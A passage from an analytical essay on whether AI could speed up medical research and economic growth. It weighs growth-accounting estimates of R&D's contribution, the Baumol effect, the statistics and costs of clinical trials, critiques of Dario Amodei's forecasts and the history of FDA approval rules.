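The omission also weakens a cross-check in the essay. The US spends about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private R&D, and Erdil and Barnett point out that this matches the five-to-one ratio between the contributions of capital and private R&D to productivity growth. But firms base their R&D spending on what they expect to earn from it, while the bureau's figure measures only the benefits that go to others. There is no reason for the two ratios to match, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

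The bureau also does not observe the spillovers directly. It assumes that private R&D yields other firms a return of 30% a year, a figure it took from many earlier studies, and multiplies this by the growth in the stock of R&D. If the true return were 60%, the contribution would be 0.4 points instead of 0.2. For public R&D, the bureau's staff had much less evidence and assumed a return of 10%. This gave a contribution of 0.04 points a year from 1987 to 2010, a fifth of the figure that Erdil and Barnett use.

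Their higher figure has better evidence behind it. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) identified major postwar changes in the research budgets of five US agencies that seemed unrelated to other influences on productivity, and followed productivity for 15 years after each. Extra money for non-defence research raised productivity, most clearly after 8 to 15 years. The paper's estimate of the public share of total factor productivity growth was about a quarter in an earlier version and is a fifth, or 0.19 percentage points a year since 1990, in the December 2025 version. This revision barely changes Epoch AI's total. The estimate could still be too low, because Fieldhouse and Mertens found no reliable effect for defence research and counted it as zero, although the Defense Department's research agency helped create the internet.

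The delay of 8 to 15 years also matters because Amodei's forecast covers 5 to 10 years. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, suggest a shorter average delay of 6.5 years for all R&D, but 20 years for basic research. Even if AI doubled the rate of discovery tomorrow, much of the effect on productivity might come after the forecast period.

### Who gets the credit for capital

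Capital is a larger source of uncertainty than any of these. When a factory replaces its machines with better ones, a conventional growth account attributes the resulting growth to investment, even though research may have made the new machines worth buying. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges this limitation in its note.

Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, avoid this by measuring capital relative to output. If a new technology raises output by 10% and firms respond by buying 10% more machines, the ratio of capital to output doesn't change, so the method attributes all of the growth to the technology. By this measure, new ideas account for about 1.6 of the 2 percentage points of annual growth in American output per hour between 1950 and 2007. Most of that came from the rising share of workers in advanced countries who do research. Charles Jones (2021),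 in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, lowered the estimate for ideas to about 1 point of growth in income per person. He subtracted 0.3 points for the better use of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, and 0.2 points because more people had jobs.

| Account | Period | Annual growth | Credited to R&D or new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1988–2022 | 1.9% | 0.4 points (21%) |
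| The same, plus direct returns to private R&D | 1988–2022 | 1.9% | about 0.6 points (32%) |
| Charles Jones | since the 1950s | 2.0% | about 1.0 point (50%) |
| Fernald and Jones | 1950–2007 | 2.0% | about 1.6 points (79%) |

The higher figures also have a weakness. They are calculated by attributing to ideas whatever growth is left after the other items, and then assuming that researchers produced those ideas. Erdil and Barnett call a similar assumption in another paper unsupported, since total factor productivity varies for many other reasons. Part of the gap between the estimates also comes from whether they count ideas from outside formal R&D, such as a foreman's quicker way to load a truck. Formal research probably contributes more than a fifth of growth, but nobody has shown that it contributes anywhere near four fifths.

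Research can have a very high return even if it produces only a small share of growth, because the US spends so little on R&D. Jones and Summers start from the extreme assumption that R&D produces all growth in income per person. On that assumption, a year's R&D, which costs 2.7% of GDP, makes the economy permanently 1.8% larger. At a discount rate of 5%, that gain is worth 36% of a year's GDP, so each dollar of research returns $13.30. When they include the cost of the capital that growth also requires, the return drops to between $4 and $9. If R&D raised growth by only the 0.4 percentage points in Epoch AI's account, the first calculation would still give a return of about $3 per dollar.

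Epoch AI's own figures imply that the first extra dollar raises output two or three times as much when spent on research as on labour in general. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as 1% more R&D. But the US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour, or about 13 times as much as on all R&D if a third of research budgets goes on other things. Erdil and Barnett may still be right that automating ordinary jobs would add more in total, since there are far more of them and research would presumably run into diminishing returns sooner.

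### A count of what medical scientists do

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over much ordinary work before it can take over research. To show how much of research is something other than thinking, they reviewed 14 tasks listed for medical scientists in O*NET, a survey of American occupations. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six: standardising drug dosages and procedures, teaching, writing articles, writing grant applications, conferring with health departments and advising physicians. Only one of these is among the survey's five most important tasks. They then had the AI model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and concluded that much of research requires physical work or long stretches of independent action.

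Six out of 14 is 43%, but this does not mean that AI could do 43% of medical research. The list doesn't show how many hours or dollars each task takes, and Benjamin Jones's calculations depend on spending. "Study animal and human health and physiological processes" describes most of the job, but it counts as one entry, just as "write applications for research grants" does. Teaching students and advising physicians also count towards the six, though neither is research.

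The count also depends on the kind of AI assumed. Erdil and Barnett classified planning and directing studies, and developing new methods, as requiring more than abstract reasoning, but Amodei's powerful AI would do both. Reclassifying those two tasks raises the count to eight of 14, or 57%, above the 53% that AI has to automate for a tenfold speedup in Jones's main example. Because this change reverses the conclusion, the count can't settle much. The list better supports the weaker claim that many of the important tasks involve handling samples, animals and instruments.

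Erdil and Barnett discuss one possible exception, AI that speeds up research on AI itself. If such research needed only researchers' effort, they would put the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration at about even. They think it also needs computing power for experiments, which has to be manufactured. If effort and computing power were about as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in American manufacturing, the acceleration would stop before efficiency had risen tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how substitutable the two are in AI research.

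### Slow sectors and the double bottleneck

Economists have a further reason to doubt that fast progress in a few fields would transform the economy. In 1967 William Baumol described a problem, now called the Baumol effect, that arises when productivity grows quickly in some industries and slowly in others. Wages have to rise in the slow industries too, or their workers would leave, so the products of those industries become relatively expensive. If people keep buying them anyway, the slow industries take up a growing share of spending and pull down the growth of the whole economy. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, points out that farming, manufacturing and calculation all became vastly more productive, and that spending moved to health care, education and restaurant meals as a result. Another doubling of farm productivity would add little to GDP.

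Suppose people spend half their income on software and half on care, and always buy the two in the same proportion, whatever their prices. Productivity in both grows by 2% a year until AI raises the rate for software to 20%. At first the economy grows by 11% a year. But software keeps getting cheaper relative to care, so after 20 years it takes less than 4% of spending, and growth is back down to about 2.7%. However long the software boom lasts, living standards are never more than double what they would have been without it. In practice people would buy more of whatever became cheap, so growth would slow less than this.

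Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which the slowest tasks hold back a research programme and the slowest sectors hold back the economy. To make the whole economy grow ten times as fast, AI would have to overcome the bottlenecks in a large share of research fields, including those that serve construction, schools and nursing homes.

The Baumol effect could also make productivity gains in medicine more valuable. Spending has shifted towards sectors such as health care, so if AI made health care more productive, it would raise GDP more than an equal gain in farming would. To do this, AI would have to change how hospitals and care homes use people's time as well as which drugs they have.

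Jones's more modest scenario assumes that AI raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. This 1.44-fold speedup equals his ceiling for AI that perfects half of what research machines do now. After 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. After ten years, though, they would be only about 8% higher than at the old rate. An economist can therefore expect AI to change the world enormously but have little effect on the growth figures during Amodei's window.

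### The value of health outside GDP

Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, lists antibiotics among the great inventions of the past 150 years, a period in which American growth stayed close to 2% a year. Most people would still think antibiotics mattered. GDP includes what patients pay for a course of penicillin and the work they do after they recover, but not the value to them of being alive.

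The main answer to Erdil and Barnett is that GDP misses much of the benefit of medical research. Jones and Summers list health among the reasons their estimates of the return to research may be too low, because GDP per person poorly reflects death and illness. Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020) adds that the calculation includes the costs of medical research but omits many of its benefits, so removing those costs would raise the estimated return on all other research. The official accounts have the same gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* says the bureau assumed a low return on public research partly because some of it does not appear in measures of growth, and gives the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, as an example.

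Economists can value longer lives by looking at how much people pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. If workers want an extra $700 a year to accept an added 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them together receive $7 million for one expected death. Using this approach, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel of the University of Chicago estimated in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) that gains in American life expectancy after 1970 were worth about $3.2 trillion a year, or about half of GDP. They valued a 1% reduction in cancer deaths at nearly $500 billion. At that rate, the 95% reduction that Amodei predicts would be worth about $47 trillion, more than four times American GDP in 2000.

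Nobody can tax or spend these sums, and they depend heavily on the value that economists put on a life. But they are so large that health would remain a major part of research's contribution even if that value were much lower. Growth accounts are a fair test of Altman's claims about abundance, but they are a poor test of promises to end disease. Amodei and Hassabis promised cures before they promised growth. Someone who cares mainly about cancer could accept every number in the Epoch AI essay and still want AI to work on research first.

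### Whether new medicine needs a larger economy

In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett write that AI will speed up medical progress, like economic growth, mainly by automating work outside R&D. Their growth accounts cannot support this claim because they omit most of the value of health. In August 2025, Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Erdil argued separately, in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, that the world economy is too small to support the medicine people hope for, and that AI will help most by enlarging it.

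Their main example is the MRI scanner. In 1925, no amount of spending on medical research could have put one in every large hospital. The scanner's magnet must be cooled almost to absolute zero with liquid helium, and reliable helium plants and distribution networks did not exist until mid-century. The scanner also needs very sensitive radio electronics, which engineers had hardly developed before the 1940s, and affordable computers fast enough to turn the signals into pictures, which arrived in the 1970s. Other industries developed most of this technology for their own purposes.

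Barnett and colleagues make a similar point about penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but it remained largely confined to laboratories until the 1940s, when wartime investment made large-scale fermentation possible. Engineers drew on methods from the production of explosives, aviation fuel and rubber. Barnett and colleagues expect future treatments to depend on other industries in the same way. They think extending human lifespans beyond 120 years will take technologies such as molecular-scale cell repair, with whole new industries to supply the materials.

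The three authors run Mechanize, which sells tools for automating work. It builds simulated tasks on which AI models can practise software engineering, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. They conclude that automating ordinary work is the best route to better medicine, a view that also supports their business. Amodei, too, sells the technology whose benefits he predicts.

The MRI case is convincing for machines that depend on several other industries. Penicillin supports the argument less well, because the delay ended within a few years once wartime governments urgently wanted the drug. This suggests that priorities mattered as well as the size of the economy, and it fits Amodei's view that a determined effort can get around a bottleneck.

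The argument applies much more to some of Amodei's predictions than to others. Doubling the human lifespan may well require industries that don't exist yet, although nobody knows enough to say which. Many new vaccines and cancer drugs would need only the kinds of factory that drug companies already have. The longest delay for a pill that prevented Alzheimer's might be proving that it works, because researchers would have to follow healthy people until enough of those not taking it became ill.

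## Clinical trial records: how long it takes to learn that a drug works

In 2025 the median drug took ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data. Ten years would take up all of Amodei's 5-to-10-year window. He expects trials to become much shorter because he thinks AI will design drugs that work much better.

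### Phases, failure rates and costs

Companies first test a new drug on cells and animals. In Phase I they give it to a small number of people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase II is a small trial in patients with the disease and gives the first real evidence of whether the drug works. Phase III tests it on a larger group of patients, and the company then applies to a regulator for approval.

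| Stage | Drugs that pass | Typical time | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell and animal tests | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | $12 million |
| Phase I | 47% | about 2 years | $25 million, with Phase II |
| Phase II | 28% | 6.7 years, with Phase III | included above |
| Phase III | 55% | included above | $90 million |
| Application and review | 92% | about 1 year | $5 million |

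The pass rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* and cover 2014 to 2023. The costs come from a 2024 report for the US health department, which a biotech investor discusses in The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*. The $25 million is the report's total for human trials minus the cost of Phase III. Times are harder to find. The 6.7 years is a typical figure from *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*, and the two years for Phase I are roughly what is left of IQVIA's ten years.

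Multiplying the four pass rates gives 6.7%, so for each drug that reaches the market, companies start about 15 in Phase I, seven in Phase II and two in Phase III. The overall rate was 10.4% in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. Some failures are commercial. Norstella notes that companies drop many drugs that seem unlikely to be the first or the best in a crowded field, so a 28% pass rate in Phase II does not mean that the other 72% were all ineffective.

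The costs in the table leave out failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Estimates that include one or both range from $161 million to $4.54 billion per approved drug. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* quotes an estimate that the three phases take 10.8 years and cost $671 million for a cancer drug, including failures and capital costs. By the same estimate, the chance of getting through all three is less than 5%.

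In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of more than 99%. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. The pattern continued through the invention of genetic engineering, the Human Genome Project and a collapse in the price of DNA sequencing. Approvals are still around 50 a year.

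Eroom's law counts against the expectation that better discovery tools will produce more medicines by themselves. Benjamin Jones's model of research would predict this pattern if trials were the bottleneck, and The Century of Biology argues that the rising cost of trials is the main cause. A co-founder of the drug company Regeneron has said that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. But the law measures drugs per dollar, so it doesn't directly measure how long each drug takes, and it counts a cure the same as a marginal improvement.

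The newsletter's author still invests in discovery because drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed as others. Choosing better candidates therefore helps, even though half a century of new tools hasn't reversed the overall trend.

### Amodei's argument about weak drugs

Amodei dislikes the bureaucracy around trials, but he attributes a lot of their slowness, "though by no means all", to drugs that barely work or whose benefits are ambiguous. The average cancer drug adds a few months of survival and has serious side effects, so a company needs a huge study to show that it does more good than harm, and regulators then face a difficult trade-off. The process goes faster when a drug works really well. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months and which he thinks should have taken about two.

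From this he estimates that a drug would take roughly one year from start to finish. He expects each project to need only "a few tries", or fewer if AI makes laboratory tests better at predicting what happens in people. He considers that pace compatible with his forecast, with many projects running in parallel.

Amodei is right about existing cancer drugs. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives the example of Avastin, which extended median survival in advanced lung cancer from 10.3 months to 12.3 months.

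The statistics also support him. Let d be the effect size, meaning how much better patients do on the drug than without it, divided by the normal variation between patients (the standard deviation). A trial then needs about

n = 16 / d²

patients in each arm, that is, 16/d² on the drug and as many in the comparison group. With n patients per arm, chance alone makes the gap between the two averages vary by about √(2/n) standard deviations. The true effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as that: 1.96 times to pass the usual test of significance, and a further 0.84 to pass it in four trials out of five. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives 15.7/d², which statisticians round to 16.

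A two-arm trial needs 400 patients per arm to detect an effect size of 0.2, which is small, and 25 per arm to detect one of 0.8. If a company recruits 50 patients a month, it fills the first trial in 16 months and the second in one.

Sixteen months is close to the actual median enrolment period, which rose to more than 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026). Much stronger drugs could shorten that considerably, because their trials would need fewer patients. But the number of patients doesn't fully explain slow enrolment, since trials became slightly smaller and simpler in 2025 and still took longer to fill. IQVIA attributes much of the increase in enrolment time to the number of cancer trials.

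Companies also lose time between trials. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) reported that these gaps totalled about 17 months per drug in 2024, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reported that they grew by three months in 2025. Companies may use this time to analyse results, raise money and plan the next trial. Clearer results might speed up the analysis and fundraising, so Amodei's argument could apply here too, though less directly than to enrolment.

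A trial platform for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, shows how much the length of a trial depends on its organisation. A company that joins can test a drug on about 160 patients from 54 hospitals and clinics, or about three patients per site. The main comparison follows patients for six months, but the whole process takes 37 months. That is still less than half of the typical 6.7 years, because the platform combines Phases II and III in a single trial, which saves time even if the drugs are no more effective.

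### What a large effect does not shorten

To detect rare side effects, a company has to test a drug on many patients, however well the drug works. If the drug seriously harms 1 person in 1,000, the company has to treat about 3,000 people to be 95% sure of seeing even one case, because the chance that none of them is harmed is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. It would need more patients if the harm also occurs in people who don't take the drug, as heart attacks do.

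How much this matters depends on who takes the drug. Patients with a deadly cancer would probably accept an unknown 1-in-1,000 risk for a cure, and doctors could keep looking for rare harms after approval. Healthy people who take a pill for decades to prevent Alzheimer's have more reason to want it tested on 3,000 patients first, and Amodei's compressed century includes a good deal of prevention.

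The COVID vaccines needed even larger trials. Both mRNA vaccines prevented about 95% of cases, but each company enrolled at least 30,000 people. Most people do not catch a particular infection within a few months, so only a very large group produces enough cases to compare. The trials finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast and governments had made speed almost the only priority.

Two months would have been difficult even in 2020, because the doses were three or four weeks apart and people needed another week or two to develop full protection. That would have left only about a month for infections to accumulate. The vaccines show that nine months is possible for a very effective product when patients, money and official attention are plentiful, but a country of geniuses would not supply those conditions for hundreds of drugs at once.

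Diseases that progress slowly cause a different delay, because it takes longer to see whether a treatment extends life. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. In the first, the cancer had spread to other parts of the body, and about 20% of such patients survive for five years. The median follow-up was 12.8 months, and the trial took three years. In the second, the cancer had not spread, and about 80% of such patients survive for five years. The median follow-up was 9.1 years, and the trial took 18 years. Both treatments extended life, but the second took much longer to prove because patients who did not receive it also lived for a long time.

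### A drug's path through the pipeline

This table combines the stages to show how much time each kind of speedup would save. IQVIA's ten years include roughly nine years of trials and one of review. They exclude discovery, which varies widely in length, so the five years shown for it are an assumption.

| Scenario | Discovery | Trials | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 years | 9 years | 1 year | 15 years |
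| Discovery ten times as fast | 6 months | 9 years | 1 year | 10.5 years |
| One-year trials and two-month review | 5 years | 1 year | 2 months | 6.2 years |
| All of these | 6 months | 1 year | 2 months | 1.7 years |

Making discovery ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.4 times as fast. Shortening trials and review speeds it up more, even without faster discovery. With all three changes, a drug reaches patients about nine times as fast as today, close to the tenfold speedup that Amodei predicts for biology. On his estimate of 7 to 8 years for trials and review, the process would take about 8 years in total if only discovery became ten times as fast.

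The totals in the table are latencies, which determine whether a drug arrives within the 5-to-10-year window. At 10.5 years, no drug that AI discovers after the start of the window would arrive in time, however many there are. AI could still help with drugs that were already in trials, for instance by finding new uses for them. At 1.7 years, patients would get almost everything that companies started in the first eight years. A team that had to learn from each failure before trying again could make nearly six attempts in ten years, or almost three in five years, which fits Amodei's "few tries".

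Once it takes little time to learn whether a drug works, the number of drugs that can get through trials each year becomes the limit. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute, which expects 70 to 80 a year for the next five years. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) counted 4,364 industry trials that finished or reached their main endpoint in 2025, 11% fewer than the year before.

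Suppose ten times as much progress meant ten times as many new drugs, or 790 a year. If only 6.7% of candidates succeeded, companies would have to start about 11,800 drugs in Phase I every year, compared with very roughly 1,200 now. If half succeeded, they would need to start only about 1,600. This difference is the best argument for AI that merely picks better candidates, since the existing trial system could then deliver several times as many medicines. A few outstanding drugs could also be worth more than hundreds of ordinary ones, in which case the same progress would require fewer new drugs.

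### Teslo's critique

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo accuses Amodei of confusing the success rate of trials with their speed. Teslo has a PhD in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for faster and cheaper trials. Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution reprinted parts of the essay without comment.

Teslo's essay responds to a podcast interview from early 2026 and quotes Amodei as saying that trials might "take one year". This misattributes a remark by the podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript Patel published with *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel says "suppose it takes a year" just after Amodei says that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The error barely affects Teslo's argument, because Amodei's 2024 essay does count on about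 a year per drug.

Teslo mainly argues that a better drug doesn't make a trial run faster. The company still has to recruit 1,000 patients at ten sites, satisfy unclear regulations, ship refrigerated vials between states and wait for the drug to act. The early evidence on drugs found with AI fits this argument. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a higher Phase I success rate at small companies but no effect on speed.

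Success rates and the time it takes to get a treatment are less separate than Teslo suggests. If researchers test candidates for a disease one after another and 28% pass Phase II, they need an average of 3.6 attempts to get one through. At 80%, they would need 1.25. Patients would get a treatment much sooner, even if each trial took as long as it does now.

Teslo's best evidence comes from osteoporosis, the loss of bone that mostly affects women after menopause. Researchers can imitate the disease in rats by removing the rats' ovaries, and the results predict human results so well that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Despite this success rate, only two candidates remain in late-stage development. A Phase III trial has to run until enough patients break bones, which takes 10,000 to 16,000 participants and three to five years, and costs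 between $500 million and $1 billion.

This shows that reliable drugs are not enough to attract investment. It is less informative about the very strong drugs that Amodei predicts. Suppose 1% of patients in the comparison group break a bone each year. By the same kind of calculation as before, a trial of a drug that prevents 30% of fractures needs about 4,800 patients per arm for three years, which is close to the size of real trials. If the drug prevents 80%, the trial needs about 480 per arm over the same period. Alternatively, the company could keep 4,800 per arm and get an answer in about four months, if the drug worked from the first day.

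A bone drug would not work from the first day, and four months is too short to reveal harms that take years to appear. New drugs also have to compete with old ones. If patients in the comparison group take a drug that prevents half of all fractures, a trial of the drug that prevents 80% needs about 2,000 patients per arm over three years instead of 480. So Amodei's argument holds only partly for osteoporosis, and it gets weaker as existing treatments improve.

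Teslo considers ageing the extreme case and expects that proving an effect on mortality would require following large numbers of people for decades. That seems too pessimistic for a drug as powerful as the ones Amodei has in mind. Suppose 2% of a group of 70-year-olds would die in the next year and the risk then rose by 9% a year, roughly as in rich countries. If a drug stopped ageing completely, so that the risk stayed at 2%, a trial with about 9,000 people could detect the difference in deaths after five years. If it only halved the pace of ageing, the trial would need about 35,000 people.

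Even at five years per attempt, there is time for two attempts at most. Amodei recognizes this problem and wants researchers to find reliable biological markers of ageing, so that they can learn from each experiment without waiting for people to die.

### Whether AI needs human data first

Teslo distinguishes large Phase III trials, which mainly validate a drug, from small early trials, where researchers learn how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Companies train most of their drug-discovery AI on data from cells and animals, and Teslo doubts that it can predict human results with near certainty without much more human data. Researchers can only get that data by running trials, so the speed of early trials limits how quickly the AI can improve.

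Animal results are a poor guide in many fields. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reviews treatments for sudden injuries that researchers had tested in small rodents. It followed 83 drugs that went on to human trials. Only three were clear successes, meaning new drugs that regulators approved for the use tested in the animals, and another four succeeded with caveats. Osteoporosis is unusual because results in rats are such a good guide to results in humans. Nobody knows how many other diseases have an equally good model that researchers have yet to find, and the returns to intelligence in drug discovery depend heavily on that number.

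A reader commenting on the essay at Asimov Press objected that Teslo had the wrong kind of AI in mind. The reader argued that an AI as capable as the best researchers would need no more data than they do, and that it might invent faster ways to get data, such as accurate simulations or organs grown in a lab from a patient's own cells. The reader added that nobody would insist on a 15-year study if every patient with a chronic disease became perfectly healthy within a few months.

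The objection about AI is fair, since Amodei was describing a system that does everything biologists do. But "no more data than human researchers" is a low standard, because only about one in 15 of the drugs that human researchers take into Phase I reaches the market. Researchers would also have to test a simulation against human results before anyone could rely on it, so the first round of trials would probably run at about today's speed. The point about miracle cures is sound for people who are already ill, but it doesn't apply to prevention trials, where everyone is healthy at the start.

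In another exchange, a sceptic of the objection argued that the mathematician John von Neumann was no better at discovering drugs than a mediocre pharmaceutical scientist today, because intelligence is sometimes not enough. The reader replied that von Neumann helped to invent the computer, which has since contributed to countless drugs. Both points are true. The example supports the reader's view of how much intelligence can achieve, but because the computer took decades to affect medicine, it also supports the sceptic's doubts about speed.

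Another reader asked whether AI could make finding and monitoring patients so cheap that long trials would no longer deter investors. The reply was that AI could search health records for suitable patients if privacy rules allowed, but that monitoring depends on devices. People can already wear sensors that track sleep and heart rate, but no comparable device yet analyses their blood at home.

### How long trials deter private research

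Budish and colleagues found that companies avoid drugs that take a long time to test. They matched records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with the survival rates of the patients who could enrol. Metastatic cancers, with a five-year survival rate of about 10%, had nearly 12,000 trials, while cancers that had not spread, with a rate of about 70%, had about 6,000. Recurrent cancers, which have a very poor outlook, had more than 17,000 trials, and prevention had about 500. Across types and stages of cancer, each extra 10 percentage points of five-year survival was associated with 8.7% less research.

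A shortage of scientific opportunities probably does not explain why early cancers attract less research. Budish and colleagues tested this by looking at cancers for which companies may use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood count that stands in for survival and is available much sooner. For those cancers, longer survival did not go with less research. According to Teslo's summary of the study, about 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with only about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment.

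Governments and companies both did less research where patients survived longer, but the drop was steeper for companies. Budish and colleagues suggest two reasons. Managers may be too impatient, and patents run for a fixed term, usually from the date of invention rather than the first sale. If a company files a 20-year patent and starts its trial immediately, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves two. A company paid for the short prostate cancer trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

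Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because long trials had kept some research from being done. Valued at $100,000 each, those years come to $89 billion. The estimate is rough and assumes that extra research would have improved survival in early cancers as much as it did elsewhere.

If AI makes promising molecules cheap but leaves trials as they are, companies will have more candidates than they can afford to test, and the finding implies that they will tend to choose those with quick results. A founder of a drug-development company recalls a large firm telling him that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to take forward. Companies would test treatments for advanced cancer first and pills to prevent cancer, dementia or ageing last, although prevention accounts for much of what Amodei promises.

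The same evidence suggests that shorter trials would also increase research investment. Teslo quotes the study's estimate that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If that effect compounded over the eight years that one-year trials would save, investment would rise to between 1.7 and 5.2 times its present level. The upper figure is not very reliable, because eight years is far outside the changes that the study observed.

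Surrogate endpoints are the most obvious way to learn sooner whether a drug works against a slow disease. All six cancer-prevention products that American regulators had approved by 2015 relied on either surrogates or publicly funded trials. But a drug can improve the surrogate measurement without helping the patient, and one reader at Asimov Press worried that companies would advertise benefits that nobody had checked. Someone replied that letting some ineffective drugs through was acceptable as long as patients got more good ones overall.

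## Drug approval rules: how much delay they cause and how fast they change

Tyler Cowen (2025) argued in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that if AI gave drug companies ten times as many good ideas, the rate at which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs would become the limit on new medicines. Cowen expects this to last until the FDA "gets its act together". In June 2024, the economics website Econlib published a similar reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that computer simulations would eventually replace clinical trials. According to the post, AI could do a great deal for medicine in a lightly regulated market, but Kurzweil had overlooked how much power the FDA has.

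The economist Eli Dourado had already applied the argument to other industries in 2023. He named housing, energy, transport and health as large industries whose main bottlenecks are legal and political, which is why computers and smartphones did little for them. He expects AI to do little for them either, unless people do the slow political work of changing the rules. In health, he thinks AI would help most by making it cheaper to bring drugs to market. But he blames most of the rise in trial costs on dysfunction in the industry, and a new FDA rule would not fix that.

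### Review times and required trials

The rules delay a drug in two ways. The company has to run the trials the FDA requires and then wait while the agency reviews the results.

FDA review is fairly short. The agency's *Performance Report to Congress* gives the median time from application to approval in fiscal year 2025 as 8 months for drugs with priority review and 12 months for the rest, almost the same as in 2016. The FDA gives priority to drugs that would significantly improve treatment for people with a serious condition. Its targets are 6 months for priority drugs and 10 months for others, counted from about two months after the application arrives, so the median times match the targets.

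On its own, cutting the review to two months would save only ten months on the 15-year path from discovery to approval set out earlier, making the process 6% faster. The cut would matter much more if Amodei were right about trials. With six months of discovery and one year of trials, it would reduce the total from 2.5 years to 1.7.

Cowen's point is about the number of drugs as well as the wait for each one. Companies filed 157 applications in fiscal year 2025, and the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* counts 46 new drugs approved that calendar year, 44 of them on time. The agency does not appear to have a large backlog of finished drugs caused by a lack of staff. If AI led to ten times as many applications, the agency would need far more reviewers, and it has recently been losing them. PharmaVoice reported mass layoffs and a leadership exodus at the agency in 2025, and cited analysts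 who found that the share of review deadlines missed had risen from about 4% to 11%.

The required trials cause most of the delay. Tomas Philipson, an economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Fox News in *New paper urges Warp Speed-style overhaul to get lifesaving medicines to patients* that companies spend most of that time proving that a drug works, and less on safety. *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases*, from the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, an advocacy group where he is a senior fellow, quotes his estimate that speeding up development by one to six years would be worth $10 trillion to $49 trillion. Those sums are a reason to look for faster ways of testing drugs, but they don't show which trials the FDA could safely drop.

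### The 1962 law and the drugs that never appeared

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe deformities in babies, Congress began to require proof that drugs work. American law already covered safety, which was the problem with thalidomide. Charles Hooper and the economist David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call the 1962 law a second and worse disaster. They argue that it would have done little or nothing to prevent the first, and that it has caused deaths for six decades by reducing the number of useful drugs.

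The best-known evidence for this view is a 1973 study by Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago. Peltzman predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market two years earlier, because a drug then took about two years to develop. His model fitted the years before 1962 well. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), it predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year after that. Companies actually introduced about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, down from 42 between 1951 and 1962.

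Peltzman also found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the share of drugs that didn't work, as Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reported. He estimated that the missing drugs cost Americans $300 million to $400 million a year in avoidable sickness and death, net of any benefits of the law.

The drop was so large and sudden that the law probably caused much of it. A shortage of easy discoveries would more likely have caused a gradual decline. But Peltzman's estimate assumes that nothing else changed in 1962, and thalidomide itself may have made companies and doctors more cautious. His finding about ineffective drugs is harder to trust, because companies had not needed to run the trials that would show which older drugs worked.

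### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees to fund reviews of their applications, and the agency committed to deadlines. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, attribute about two thirds of that fall to the new system and find that much of its effect came by 1997. This suggests that when a shortage of reviewers causes delay, more money can reduce it within about five years.

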